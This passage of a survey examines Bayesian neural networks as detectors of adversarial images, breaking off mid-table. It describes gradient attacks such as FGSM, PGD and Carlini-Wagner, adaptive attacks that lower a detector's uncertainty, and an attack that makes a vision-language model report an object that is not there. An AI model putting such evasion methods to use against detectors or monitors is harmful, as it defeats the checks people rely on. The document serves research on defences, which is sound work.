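# Bayesian neural networks for detecting adversarial inputs: existing methods and why they do not scale to real use

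## Background: adversarial inputs, Bayesian networks and how the two are combined

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, instead of a single value for each weight. A BNN can make several predictions for the same input by drawing new weights from the distribution each time. If the predictions differ widely, the training data were not enough to determine the answer. Since 2017, researchers have tried to use this spread to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

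### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labels it correctly. Add a faint layer of computed noise and the same classifier labels it a gibbon, with high confidence. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reprint the picture and define an adversarial example x′ by two conditions:

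d(x′, x) < ε and ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)

The distance between the altered input x′ and the original x is below a small limit ε, but the model predicts different labels for the two. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Three norms are common: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Work on images often uses L∞ and gives ε as a fraction of 255, the top of the usual intensity scale. Under L∞, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 intensity levels.

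Finding such an input is an optimisation problem. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, write it as

x_adv = x + argmin log p(y | x + δ; w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

which reads: among all changes δ within the budget, take the one that makes the correct label y least probable under the weights w. Training adjusts the weights to make correct labels probable. The attack holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels, in the opposite direction.

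The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's error, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps of the same kind and bring the image back within ε of the original after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. It minimises the squared distance from the original plus a penalty that keeps falling until the attacker's chosen class beats every other class by a set margin. A larger margin makes the model misclassify the image more confidently, which is useful against a detector that flags uncertain predictions.

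Defending against adversarial inputs remains an unsolved problem. Attacks on spam filters go back to 2004, according to a catalogue of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The catalogue also describes a history of defences that pass weak tests and then fail stronger ones. Current models remain vulnerable to very small changes in their input. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They had full access to its internals and could change each pixel by up to 4/255, or 1.6% of the intensity range. In 38% of 469 image pairs, the model named the object the attacker had chosen, confirmed its presence when asked, and denied that the real object was there. With half that limit, the rate was 8.7%. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026)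 also finds current models vulnerable, using a less demanding attack that needs gradients only from the part of the model that encodes the image.

### Four attackers

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew and what the attack was aiming at.

The weakest attacker does not know about the detector and computes adversarial examples against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, treat this attack as the minimum test, which any defence should pass trivially. Six of the ten detectors they examined did significantly worse on it than people had believed.

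A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the detector and, for a BNN, how to draw samples from the weight distribution. Because a BNN's weights change from run to run, a competent attack draws several samples at every step and follows the error of the averaged prediction. Attacks with full knowledge can still have different goals. In one test in *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full access but used PGD only to make the classification wrong, without trying to lower the network's uncertainty.

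An adaptive attacker optimises against the detector too. Feng's group built such an attack, PGD+, which uses 40 steps to make the prediction wrong and 40 more to lower the uncertainty, all within the original budget. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes a more general attack, in which the attacker specifies a whole target distribution of predictions, including the uncertainty, and searches for the input that comes closest to producing it. NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive ones, but distinguishing the two is useful when judging detectors, because a detector can appear reliable when tested against an attacker who had full information but didn't use it against the detector.

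The last attacker has no access to the target, but can train a substitute network, use full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and send those to the target. Adversarial examples computed on one network often fool another, even when the two differ in design and training data. Deng and colleagues tested this kind of attack by computing adversarial examples on a ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, and using them against detectors built on the smaller ResNet-50.

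### What a Bayesian network computes

Bayesian training starts from a prior, p(w), which states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. The usual choice is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights. Bayes' theorem then turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

After training, the probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to its probability before training times the probability it assigns to the training labels. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

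To classify a new input x, the network averages over the posterior instead of relying on one setting. In practice it draws T settings w₁ to w_T and computes

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) × Σ p(y | x, w_t)

The probability of label y is the mean of the probabilities that the T sampled networks give it. Deng and colleagues use T = 20, and Feng and colleagues use T = 100.

The trouble lies in p(D). Computing it means integrating over every possible setting of the weights, and for a neural network nobody can do that exactly. Variational inference sidesteps the integral. It picks a family of simpler distributions q(w) and searches for the member closest to the true posterior, by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

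ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term measures how well weights drawn from q predict the training data on average. The second penalizes q for moving away from the prior, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the mismatch between the two distributions. The true posterior does not appear in this formula, but the tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Chang, 2021) gives an identity that connects them. The ELBO also equals log p(D) minus the KL divergence between q and the true posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO must bring q closer to the posterior. If q's family contains nothing that resembles the true posterior, even its best member may be a poor approximation.

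### Why disagreement might give an attack away

A BNN separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and shows up as disagreement between the sampled networks. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data will not remove it. Distinguishing the two requires the sampled networks' individual predictions, not just their average. For example, two networks that both give "cat" a probability of 0.5 have the same average as two that give it 0.9 and 0.1, but only the second pair disagrees.

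The case for detecting attacks through disagreement between sampled networks depends on where adversarial examples lie. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, a thin surface that researchers call the data manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reason that moving along this surface can change what a picture shows, for example from a cat to a dog. An adversarial change leaves the content the same to a human viewer, so it must push the image off the surface. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, argue that functions sampled from a posterior all fit the training points, because the posterior favours weights that do. Away from those points, little constrains the functions, and each takes a rather arbitrary value. If both arguments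 hold, an attack moves the image off the manifold, where the sampled networks disagree, and their disagreement reveals the attack.

A classifier's own uncertainty was also a practical substitute for measuring distance from the manifold directly. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that distance in pixels is a poor guide to how similar two pictures look, and that models of the density of natural images were hard to scale to so many dimensions.

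Each step in this argument can fail. Justin Gilmer and colleagues built a toy dataset of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, trained a network on 50 million points from it, and found adversarial examples lying exactly on the spheres, where the data are dense. Gal and Smith reply that the network lacks the right built-in symmetry, and that one that treated all rotations of a point alike would need only one training point per sphere. Their theorem says that an idealised BNN, with every symmetry of the data built in and perfect epistemic uncertainty, has no adversarial examples. Nobody has such a network, so the theorem explains why the idea was worth trying but leaves open how much of the result holds when the symmetries are partial and the posterior is approximate.

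Other explanations of adversarial examples make detection by disagreement look less promising. One is that networks behave almost linearly, so that thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Another is that the data contain statistical regularities that a network can exploit but a person cannot see. Different networks trained on the same data could easily share either fault and make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to detect. The success of transfer attacks suggests that this happens often. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied a Gaussian process classifier, a smoother relative of the BNN, in place of a BNN. They found a related failure, in which the classifier's confidence and uncertainty could both look normal while its output was wrong.

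### From disagreement to a decision

Detectors based on the hypothesis all use the same procedure. The system draws T settings of the weights and runs the input through the network under each. It averages the outputs to get a prediction and uses one of several formulas to compute a single score for how much they disagree. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input, which a person or a slower check can then examine. Otherwise, it returns the prediction.

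Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs, and the trade-off can be severe. Carlini and Wagner tested a pair of non-Bayesian detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and found that catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of the clean images.

Researchers therefore prefer measures that do not depend on a single threshold. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1.0 and random guessing gets 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the network is more certain about adversarial inputs than about clean ones, so a detector that rejects high-scoring images will tend to reject clean images and accept adversarial ones.

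Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy. They rank the test inputs by uncertainty, reject the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, and average the classifier's accuracy on the remaining inputs across these 100 cases. Their test set is half clean and half adversarial. If the classifier gets all the clean inputs right and all the adversarial ones wrong, its accuracy before any rejection is 50%.

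| Detector | What it rejects first | Average selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All the adversarial inputs | 87.5% |
| Random | Both kinds equally | 50% |
| Worst possible | All the clean inputs | 12.5% |

The nominal best and worst scores assume that accuracy changes linearly until half the inputs have been rejected, rising to 100% in the best case and falling to zero in the worst. The actual curves are not linear. After a perfect detector has rejected a fraction r of the inputs, with r below one half, accuracy on the remainder is 0.5/(1 − r). The exact areas under the curves are about 84.7% for the best case and 15.3% for the worst, so a detector that scores 15% has done as badly as possible, even though the nominal minimum is lower. The score also reflects how well the classifier resists attacks, not only how well the detector finds them. When an attack fails to fool the classifier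 on some inputs, accuracy starts above 50%, and the score rises without any improvement in detection.

By 2021 the approach had a theory and some encouraging results, but practitioners seldom used it. Deng and colleagues accepted that existing BNNs "manage to perceive adversarial examples", but blamed the low uptake on problems with training efficiency and predictive performance, which meant that these networks "cannot effectively scale up to real-world settings". They also criticized slow inference and uncertainty estimates that are not always reliable on adversarial inputs, and proposed making only the last few layers of a network Bayesian. The claim that existing BNNs can detect adversarial examples is also disputed. When Feng and colleagues corrected errors in the code behind Smith and Gal's detection results, the evidence of successful detection disappeared.

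## The existing detectors and how each approximates the posterior

Deng and colleagues cited six papers from 2017 and 2018 for their claim that existing BNNs can detect adversarial examples. Smith and Gal's paper mainly covers how to turn weight samples into a score. The other five use a range of approximate posteriors, from a method that adds no parameters to a separate neural network that generates the classifier's weights. The choice of posterior determines how much the detector has to store and compute. It also limits which adversarial inputs the detector can detect, because the sampled networks can disagree only in ways that the approximate posterior allows.

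### Dropout left on at test time

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. Each training step switches off a random selection of units, often half of those in a layer, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout normally ends with training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on afterwards. In their method, MC dropout (MC stands for Monte Carlo, or random sampling), every pass through the network switches off a new selection of units, and the varying outputs serve as samples from an approximate posterior.

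A network with MC dropout stores what an ordinary network stores, one matrix M of weights per layer. To draw a sample, it flips a biased coin for each unit feeding into the layer and sets that unit's row of weights to zero if the coin comes up tails:

W = diag(z) × M, where each z_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

Here p is the dropout rate, which the designer usually picks by hand. The method needs no extra parameters, and training hardly changes because the KL term of the ELBO approximately reduces to weight decay, the ordinary penalty on large weights. A network trained with dropout and weight decay is therefore already a BNN of this kind, which largely explains the method's popularity.

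Feinman and colleagues ran each image through a dropout network T = 50 times. They measured the variance of the softmax outputs, which are the class probabilities that the network produces in its final step:

U(x) = (1/T) × Σ ‖ŷ_t‖² − ‖(1/T) × Σ ŷ_t‖²

Here ŷ_t is the list of class probabilities from pass t, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares. Suppose a two-class classifier gives (0.9, 0.1) on one pass and (0.1, 0.9) on another. The average sum of squares is 0.82, the averaged prediction (0.5, 0.5) has a sum of squares of 0.5, and U is 0.32. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), U is zero.

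Their networks used dropout only after the last pooling layer (a layer that shrinks the image representation) and after the fully connected layers that follow it. The convolutional layers, which pick out visual features by sliding small filters over the image, were identical in all 50 passes. If an attack changes those features, every sampled network computes the same corrupted features, so the networks can disagree only in the last few layers.

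The detector did not rely on variance alone. Feinman's group reasoned that an adversarial image could end up in three kinds of place. It might be far from the training images of the class it imitates. It might be near them and also near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Or it might sit in a pocket near those images but well away from the boundary, which they expected to be very difficult to detect. Dropout variance was meant to help near the boundary. For images far from the imitated class, they added a density score:

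K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²), over all training images x_i of the predicted class

Here φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A low score means few training images of the predicted class have similar features. This score is not Bayesian, and computing it requires storing the features of the training set.

A logistic regression, a simple classifier with one coefficient per input, combined the two scores. Feinman's group trained it on adversarial examples that they made from the training images, using the same kinds of attack as in the test. That makes the test easier than real use, where the detector's owner doesn't know which attack to expect. But the test was also harder than usual in one way, because the harmless images included some with random noise about as large as the adversarial changes, so a detector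 that merely reacted to noise would do badly.

The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It reached 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. These are respectable figures, although the AUROC for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was only 0.722. The more revealing result concerns the dropout variance by itself. For each attack, Feinman's group counted how often an image's uncertainty rose above that of the unaltered original:

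| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopping once the label changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 version | 98.5% | 92.9% |

When BIM kept running after the predicted label had changed, uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. For nearly all the others, the sampled networks' predictions agreed at least as closely on the wrong label as they had on the right one.

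The size of the change cannot explain this. On CIFAR-10, the longer version of BIM moved images by an average L2 distance of 2.14, less than FGSM's 2.74, and FGSM raised uncertainty in three-quarters of cases. The version of BIM that stopped early moved images by 0.48 and raised uncertainty even more often than FGSM did. A likely explanation is that dropout variance mostly reflects how close an image is to the decision boundary, and only incidentally whether it has left the data manifold. An attack that continues past the boundary would then move the image out of the region where the dropout samples disagree.

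Feinman's group nevertheless concluded that attacks generally increase uncertainty. This was true of four of the five attacks on CIFAR-10, but an attacker can choose the fifth, the longer version of BIM. The combined detector still scored 0.954 against that attack, which rising uncertainty cannot explain. The density score fell for 98.8% of the attacked images, so the non-Bayesian half of the detector was probably responsible for most of the detection. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the dropout detector with an attack designed for it.

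### Dropout with a different training objective

Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, and dropout inherits the problem. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, trace it to the direction of the KL divergence. KL(q ‖ posterior) becomes large when the approximation q gives probability to weights that the posterior rules out, but it has no comparable penalty for missing weights that the posterior makes plausible. Minimizing it therefore favors a narrow q around one cluster of good weights. Samples from a narrow q resemble one another, which weakens a detector that depends on disagreement between them.

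Their remedy uses a wider family of measures, the alpha-divergences. Writing p(w) for the posterior, the definition is

D_α(p ‖ q) = [1 − ∫ p(w)^α × q(w)^(1−α) dw] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the divergence that variational inference minimises. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(p ‖ q), which penalises q heavily for leaving out plausible weights. A value of 0.5 lies between the two. Researchers had used alpha-divergences for BNNs before, but only with Gaussian approximations and extensive changes to existing code. Applying the earlier method directly to dropout would have meant holding a separate set of weight matrices for every image in a training batch and every sample. Li and Gal derived an approximation that changes only the loss function:

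loss = −(1/α) × Σ_n log[(1/K) × Σ_k p(y_n | x_n, w_k)^α] + weight decay

Each training image n goes through the network K times, with different units switched off each time, and p(y_n | x_n, w_k) is the probability of the correct label on pass k.

A small example shows why this might help. Suppose that two passes assign the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Ordinary variational inference averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, giving a loss of 1.20. With α = 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability, 0.5, which is 0.69. If both passes give 0.5, the loss is 0.69 under either rule. Only ordinary variational inference therefore adds a penalty when the network's samples disagree.

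Like MC dropout, the method adds no parameters to the network, and it draws samples the same way. Training takes K passes per image, usually ten in Li and Gal's experiments. With K = 1, the method reduces to ordinary variational inference. The gains depend on the architecture. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, α = 0.5 gave the best accuracy and α = 0 the worst. In a small convolutional network, α = 0 did about as well as α = 0.5 and better than α = 1.

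For the detection experiment, Li and Gal used MNIST and a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about 2.8 million weights. They took ten samples per image and measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Under FGSM attacks with step sizes up to half the pixel range, the dropout networks gave wrong labels, but their entropy kept rising as the step size grew. An ordinary network with the same architecture confidently mislabeled an image that was still recognizable as a 7.

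They also ran an attack that pushed images of the digits 1 to 9 towards the label 0, in steps of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. When they did become confident, the image also looked like a zero to a human. This is probably the most encouraging observation in the early work, because an image that looks like a zero is not much of an adversarial example. It fits the theory that a good BNN forces the attacker to change what the picture shows.

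But Li and Gal looked at curves of average entropy and example images of handwritten digits, and did not compute a detection rate. They noted that some attacks keep images close to the data by making the smallest change that fools the model. They also said the experiment was meant to demonstrate their uncertainty estimates and that much more research was needed on adversarial inputs.

### Gaussian distributions over the weights

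A more literal way to put a distribution over the weights is to give each weight its own bell curve, or Gaussian. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, called their version Bayes by Backprop. It stores two numbers for each weight, a mean μ and a number ρ that determines the spread σ. Drawing a sample means adding scaled random noise to every mean:

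w = μ + σ × ε, where σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) and ε comes from a standard Gaussian

The formula for σ keeps it positive for any ρ. Because all the randomness enters through ε, ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradients of the loss with respect to μ and ρ. Blundell's group showed that both updates reuse the gradient computed for a standard network, with some scaling and shifting.

The method doubles the number of parameters, and a recent tutorial, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), still describes it that way. Blundell's group considered this worthwhile because the doubled parameters allow an unlimited number of networks to be sampled. An ensemble of only ten separately trained networks needs ten times the parameters of a single network.

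Bayes by Backprop is limited by its mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others. If two weights affect the output only through their sum, and the data fix that sum at 1, then the pairs (0, 1) and (5, −4) fit equally well, and the true posterior stretches along a whole line of such pairs. A mean-field approximation samples each weight separately, so if it gives both a wide spread, most samples will have the wrong sum. Training therefore narrows the spreads until the approximation covers only a small region around one point on the line, which hides most of the uncertainty about the individual weights. Whether this also hides uncertainty about predictions depends on whether the pairs give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

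Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, save parameters by attaching the spreads to the rows and columns of each weight matrix:

w_ij = m_ij + u_i × v_j × ε_ij

Here u_i is the spread for input unit i and v_j is the spread for output unit j. A layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs needs n_in × n_out + n_in + n_out parameters. A layer with 1,000 of each needs 1,002,000 parameters, compared with 2,000,000 for Bayes by Backprop.

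Louizos and Welling presented this as a way to capture correlations between weights. The general form of the matrix Gaussian does capture them, but it required too much computation. The simplified version above draws a separate noise value for every weight, so the weights share spreads but are otherwise independent. Louizos and Welling also gave each layer artificial inputs and outputs, called pseudo-data, which may matter more for detection. The layer's output varies less when a real input resembles the artificial ones and keeps its larger variance when it doesn't, which is roughly the behaviour a detector needs.

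Probabilistic backpropagation, by José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams, also stores a mean and a variance for each weight, but it updates them one piece of evidence at a time and passes means and variances through the layers instead of sampled values. A single pass produces a Gaussian over the network's raw outputs, so the system can sample outputs from it without sampling any weights.

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared these three methods with MC dropout. All four networks classified MNIST digits. The matrix Gaussian and probabilistic backpropagation networks had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the Bayes by Backprop network had two layers of 1,200. MC dropout used a small convolutional network. The only attack was FGSM, computed on the prediction averaged over 100 weight samples.

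Rawat's group tracked three scores: the entropy of the averaged prediction; the variation ratio, which is the share of samples that do not predict the most common class; and mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual samples' predictions. Accuracy fell quickly as the attack got stronger, and all three scores rose in every network. The scores also rose when the adversarial images came from a separate, non-Bayesian network. Rawat's group concluded that BNNs could form the basis of a detector but did not build one or report an AUROC.

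Some of their other results make the conclusion look optimistic. Random Gaussian noise raised the scores in much the same way as the attack did. They took this as support for the hypothesis that adversarial images lie away from the data. It is also a problem for a working detector, which could flag a grainy photograph as an attack. Feinman's group had rightly counted such images as harmless.

Rawat's group also tested the networks on images of pure noise. The networks did not reliably become uncertain, even though these images were far from anything they had seen in training. Probabilistic backpropagation was very confident about noise whose pixel statistics matched those of MNIST, and the other networks also behaved inconsistently. The group suggested that architecture and preprocessing might explain some of this.

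Rawat's group acknowledged that most of their networks, except MC dropout, would not scale to large colour images. Deng and colleagues later ran both mean-field inference and MC dropout as baselines for their own method, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a budget of 16/255 and a score based on feature variance, which is how much a hidden layer's output varies across weight samples.

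| Attack on ResNet-50 | Mean-field AUROC | MC dropout AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.102 | 0.607 |
| PGD | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| PGD computed on ResNet-152 | 0.241 | 0.660 |

The mean-field network detected PGD almost perfectly when the attack targeted it directly. Against FGSM it ranked the inputs almost in reverse, with more variation on clean photographs than on adversarial ones. FGSM is the only attack Rawat's group had tested, and on MNIST it raised every score. The encouraging result on digits was evidently a poor guide even to the same attack on photographs, although the two experiments also used different scores and training methods.

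### Gaussians with a learned multiplier

Independent Gaussians form a single peak in the space of possible weights, and the true posterior is certainly more complicated. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Louizos and Welling, 2017) used a normalizing flow to build a more flexible distribution. A flow passes a random vector from a simple distribution through a series of reversible transformations. Training can adjust the transformations' parameters to turn the simple distribution into a complicated one, and its probability density remains computable because the transformations are reversible.

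Applying a flow to all the weights directly would be very expensive. One common type needs two extra matrices as large as the weight matrix for each transformation. Louizos and Welling applied the flow to a much shorter vector z, with one entry for each input unit of a layer, and used it to scale the means:

w_ij ~ Gaussian with mean z_i × μ_ij and variance σ_ij²

To draw a sample, the network generates simple noise, passes it through the flow to get z, and draws the weights. Each z_i multiplies every weight leaving unit i, so those weights vary together. For convolutional layers, z has one entry per filter.

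The network stores a mean and a variance for each weight, as in Bayes by Backprop, plus the parameters of the flow. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the means and variances take 2 million parameters. Two flow steps with 50 hidden units each, the size Louizos and Welling used, add about 300,000. The density of the weights can no longer be computed, so training replaces the ELBO with a looser bound that requires an auxiliary network.

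MC dropout is a special case of this formula. If z_i can only be 0 or 1 and the variances σ_ij² shrink to zero, the formula reduces to the dropout mask. Louizos and Welling used this connection to test dropout as an approximate posterior. On a toy problem with 20 data points, they let training choose the dropout rate, expecting that a sound approximation would improve with more freedom. The uncertainty estimates got worse, partly because the variance of a 0-or-1 variable is largest at a probability of one half, so any move away from the usual rate of 0.5 reduces the randomness. They concluded that dropout is probably not a good approximation to the posterior.

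The adversarial test used FGSM to attack LeNet, a small convolutional network, and averaged predictions over 100 weight samples. On MNIST, the flow-based network's accuracy fell almost at once to near chance, but its entropy rose almost to the maximum, which is a very clear signal for a detector. Its predictions were close to uniform over the ten digits. MC dropout kept more of its accuracy but was overconfident, with an average probability above 0.7 for its predicted class.

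Louizos and Welling then repeated the experiment on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a larger version of LeNet, and every method they tried was overconfident on the adversarial images. They suspected that the higher dimension of the images was to blame and called for further investigation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, about four times as many as an MNIST digit, but is still much smaller than the images used in practice. If the higher dimension did cause the failure, these methods would be unlikely to detect adversarial inputs in larger photographs.

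### Weights generated by a second network

Pawlowski, Brock and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, dropped the Gaussians altogether. In their method, Bayes by Hypernet, the classifier has no stored weights. A second network, called a hypernetwork, receives random noise z and outputs a complete set of weights for a layer of the classifier:

w = G(z; θ)

The detector stores only θ, the hypernetwork's parameters. Each new noise sample produces a new set of weights, and in principle the distribution over these weights can take almost any shape.

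Pawlowski's group gave each layer of the classifier its own hypernetwork, with layers of 64, 256 and 512 units. If the final 512 units connect fully to the outputs, each generated weight needs 512 parameters, compared with two in Bayes by Backprop. A LeNet with 400,000 weights would then need roughly 200 million parameters. A single hypernetwork that generated all the weights in slices used fewer parameters and trained in about a quarter of the time, but its error on MNIST was 1.1% instead of 0.73%.

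Flexibility also makes training harder, because the KL divergence in the ELBO depends on the density of q, which cannot be written down when an arbitrary network generates the weights. Pawlowski et al. estimated the divergence separately for each weight from five samples, using the distances between neighbouring values. This estimate omits the term in the true divergence that accounts for dependence among the weights.

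That omission is serious here because, in the main MNIST comparison, each hypernetwork received only one random number as noise, so all the possible versions of a layer lie along a single curve in weight space. The divergence between a distribution on such a curve and a Gaussian prior over the whole space is infinite. The method may still produce useful samples, but the objective it optimises differs considerably from the ELBO.

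Pawlowski's group attacked the first 1,000 MNIST test images with FGSM, averaging over 100 weight samples. Bayes by Hypernet lost accuracy more slowly than the other methods, and its entropy rose as its accuracy fell. Bayes by Backprop had the highest uncertainty and the steepest fall in accuracy. The group was interested in robustness and ranked its own method, Bayes by Hypernet, first. Someone building a detector might well prefer Bayes by Backprop, since a wrong answer does little harm if the system rejects the input.

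They then tested the methods on ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, using the same five CIFAR-10 classes. They described this as the first experiment with Bayesian methods other than MC dropout on a modern architecture of this kind. Bayes by Hypernet was again the most robust against strong attacks, while dropout did better against weak ones. Generating the weights added proportionally less training time on the larger network. Training took 7,896 seconds, compared with 5,269 for an ordinary network, while on MNIST it had taken 11,504 seconds, compared with 710.

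The comparison casts some doubt on the search for richer distributions. Pawlowski's group tested how uncertain each MNIST network was about images of letters, which belong to none of its classes. They scored each network by an area between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the network is more uncertain. Bayes by Backprop, the simplest of the variational methods apart from dropout, scored 0.41. Bayes by Hypernet scored 0.48, and normalizing flows and dropout both scored 0.58. Louizos and Welling had reported the opposite order for flows and independent Gaussians in a similar test, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the implementation. Pawlowski's group found that the distributions learned by the flows still closely resembled Gaussians, and questioned whether richer approximations always lead to better results.

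Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017) proposed a closely related method in *Bayesian Hypernetworks*. They made the generator reversible, so its density can be computed and the difficulty with the KL term does not arise. They found that the method could defend against adversarial examples better than dropout.

### The scale of the evidence

All five studies used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels and no more than ten classes. None tested an attack designed to change the label while keeping uncertainty low. Only Feinman and colleagues measured detection itself, and part of their detector's success came from a density score. The other four showed that average uncertainty rises under attack. This is a weaker result, because two groups of images can have different averages and still overlap so much that no threshold separates them.

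Later work moved away from the final predictions. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) compares the distributions of several hidden layers' outputs on natural and adversarial images, and reports better detection than competing methods, including against an attack customised for the detector. The evidence available when researchers first proposed BNNs as detectors was much thinner:

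| Study and approximate posterior | Data | Network | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues: MC dropout plus density | MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN | LeNet variants and a 12-layer convolutional network | FGSM, BIM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner | AUROC 0.926, 0.855 and 0.902; uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of CIFAR-10 images under the longer BIM |
| Li and Gal: dropout with alpha-divergences | MNIST | 3 hidden layers of 1,000 units | FGSM and a targeted iterative attack | Entropy rose under FGSM and stayed fairly high under the targeted attack; no AUROC |
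| Rawat and colleagues: independent Gaussians, matrix Gaussians, probabilistic backpropagation, MC dropout | MNIST | 2 hidden layers of 400 or 1,200 units; small convolutional network for dropout | FGSM | All three scores rose, as they did for random noise; no AUROC |
| Louizos and Welling: normalizing flows | MNIST, 5 classes of CIFAR-10 | LeNet and a larger LeNet | FGSM | Near-maximum entropy on MNIST; overconfident on CIFAR-10; no AUROC |
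| Pawlowski and colleagues: hypernetworks | MNIST, 5 classes of CIFAR-10 | LeNet with over 400,000 weights; ResNet-32 | FGSM | Slowest loss of accuracy on MNIST and under strong attacks on CIFAR-10; no AUROC for detection |

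## From weight samples to a detection score

Running an image through a Bayesian network T times gives a detector T lists of class probabilities, which it must reduce to a single number. Feinman's group used the variance of the probabilities, Li and Gal used the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and Rawat's group used three separate scores. Smith and Gal pointed out that researchers had mostly overlooked the effect of this choice. Two scores can rank the same pair of images in opposite orders, and some attacks cannot be detected from any of these scores.

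### Five scores computed from class probabilities

Let p_tc be the probability that pass t gives to class c, and p̂_c the average of that probability over all T passes. Three of the five scores use entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p_c × log p_c, summed over the classes

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

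- Predictive entropy, H(p̂), is the entropy of the averaged prediction.
- Expected entropy, (1/T) × Σ H(p_t), is the average of the entropies of the single passes.
- Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy.
- Softmax variance, (1/C) × Σ_c (1/T) × Σ_t (p_tc − p̂_c)², is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, averaged over the classes.
- The variation ratio is the share of passes that do not predict the most common class.

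Predictive entropy is usually read as the total uncertainty, expected entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. Mutual information is also the amount one would expect to learn about the weights if told the image's label. If all the sampled networks make the same prediction, the label gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Suppose that a classifier has two classes, cat and dog. The table gives the scores for five patterns of samples:

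| Probability of "cat" in the samples | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (tie) |
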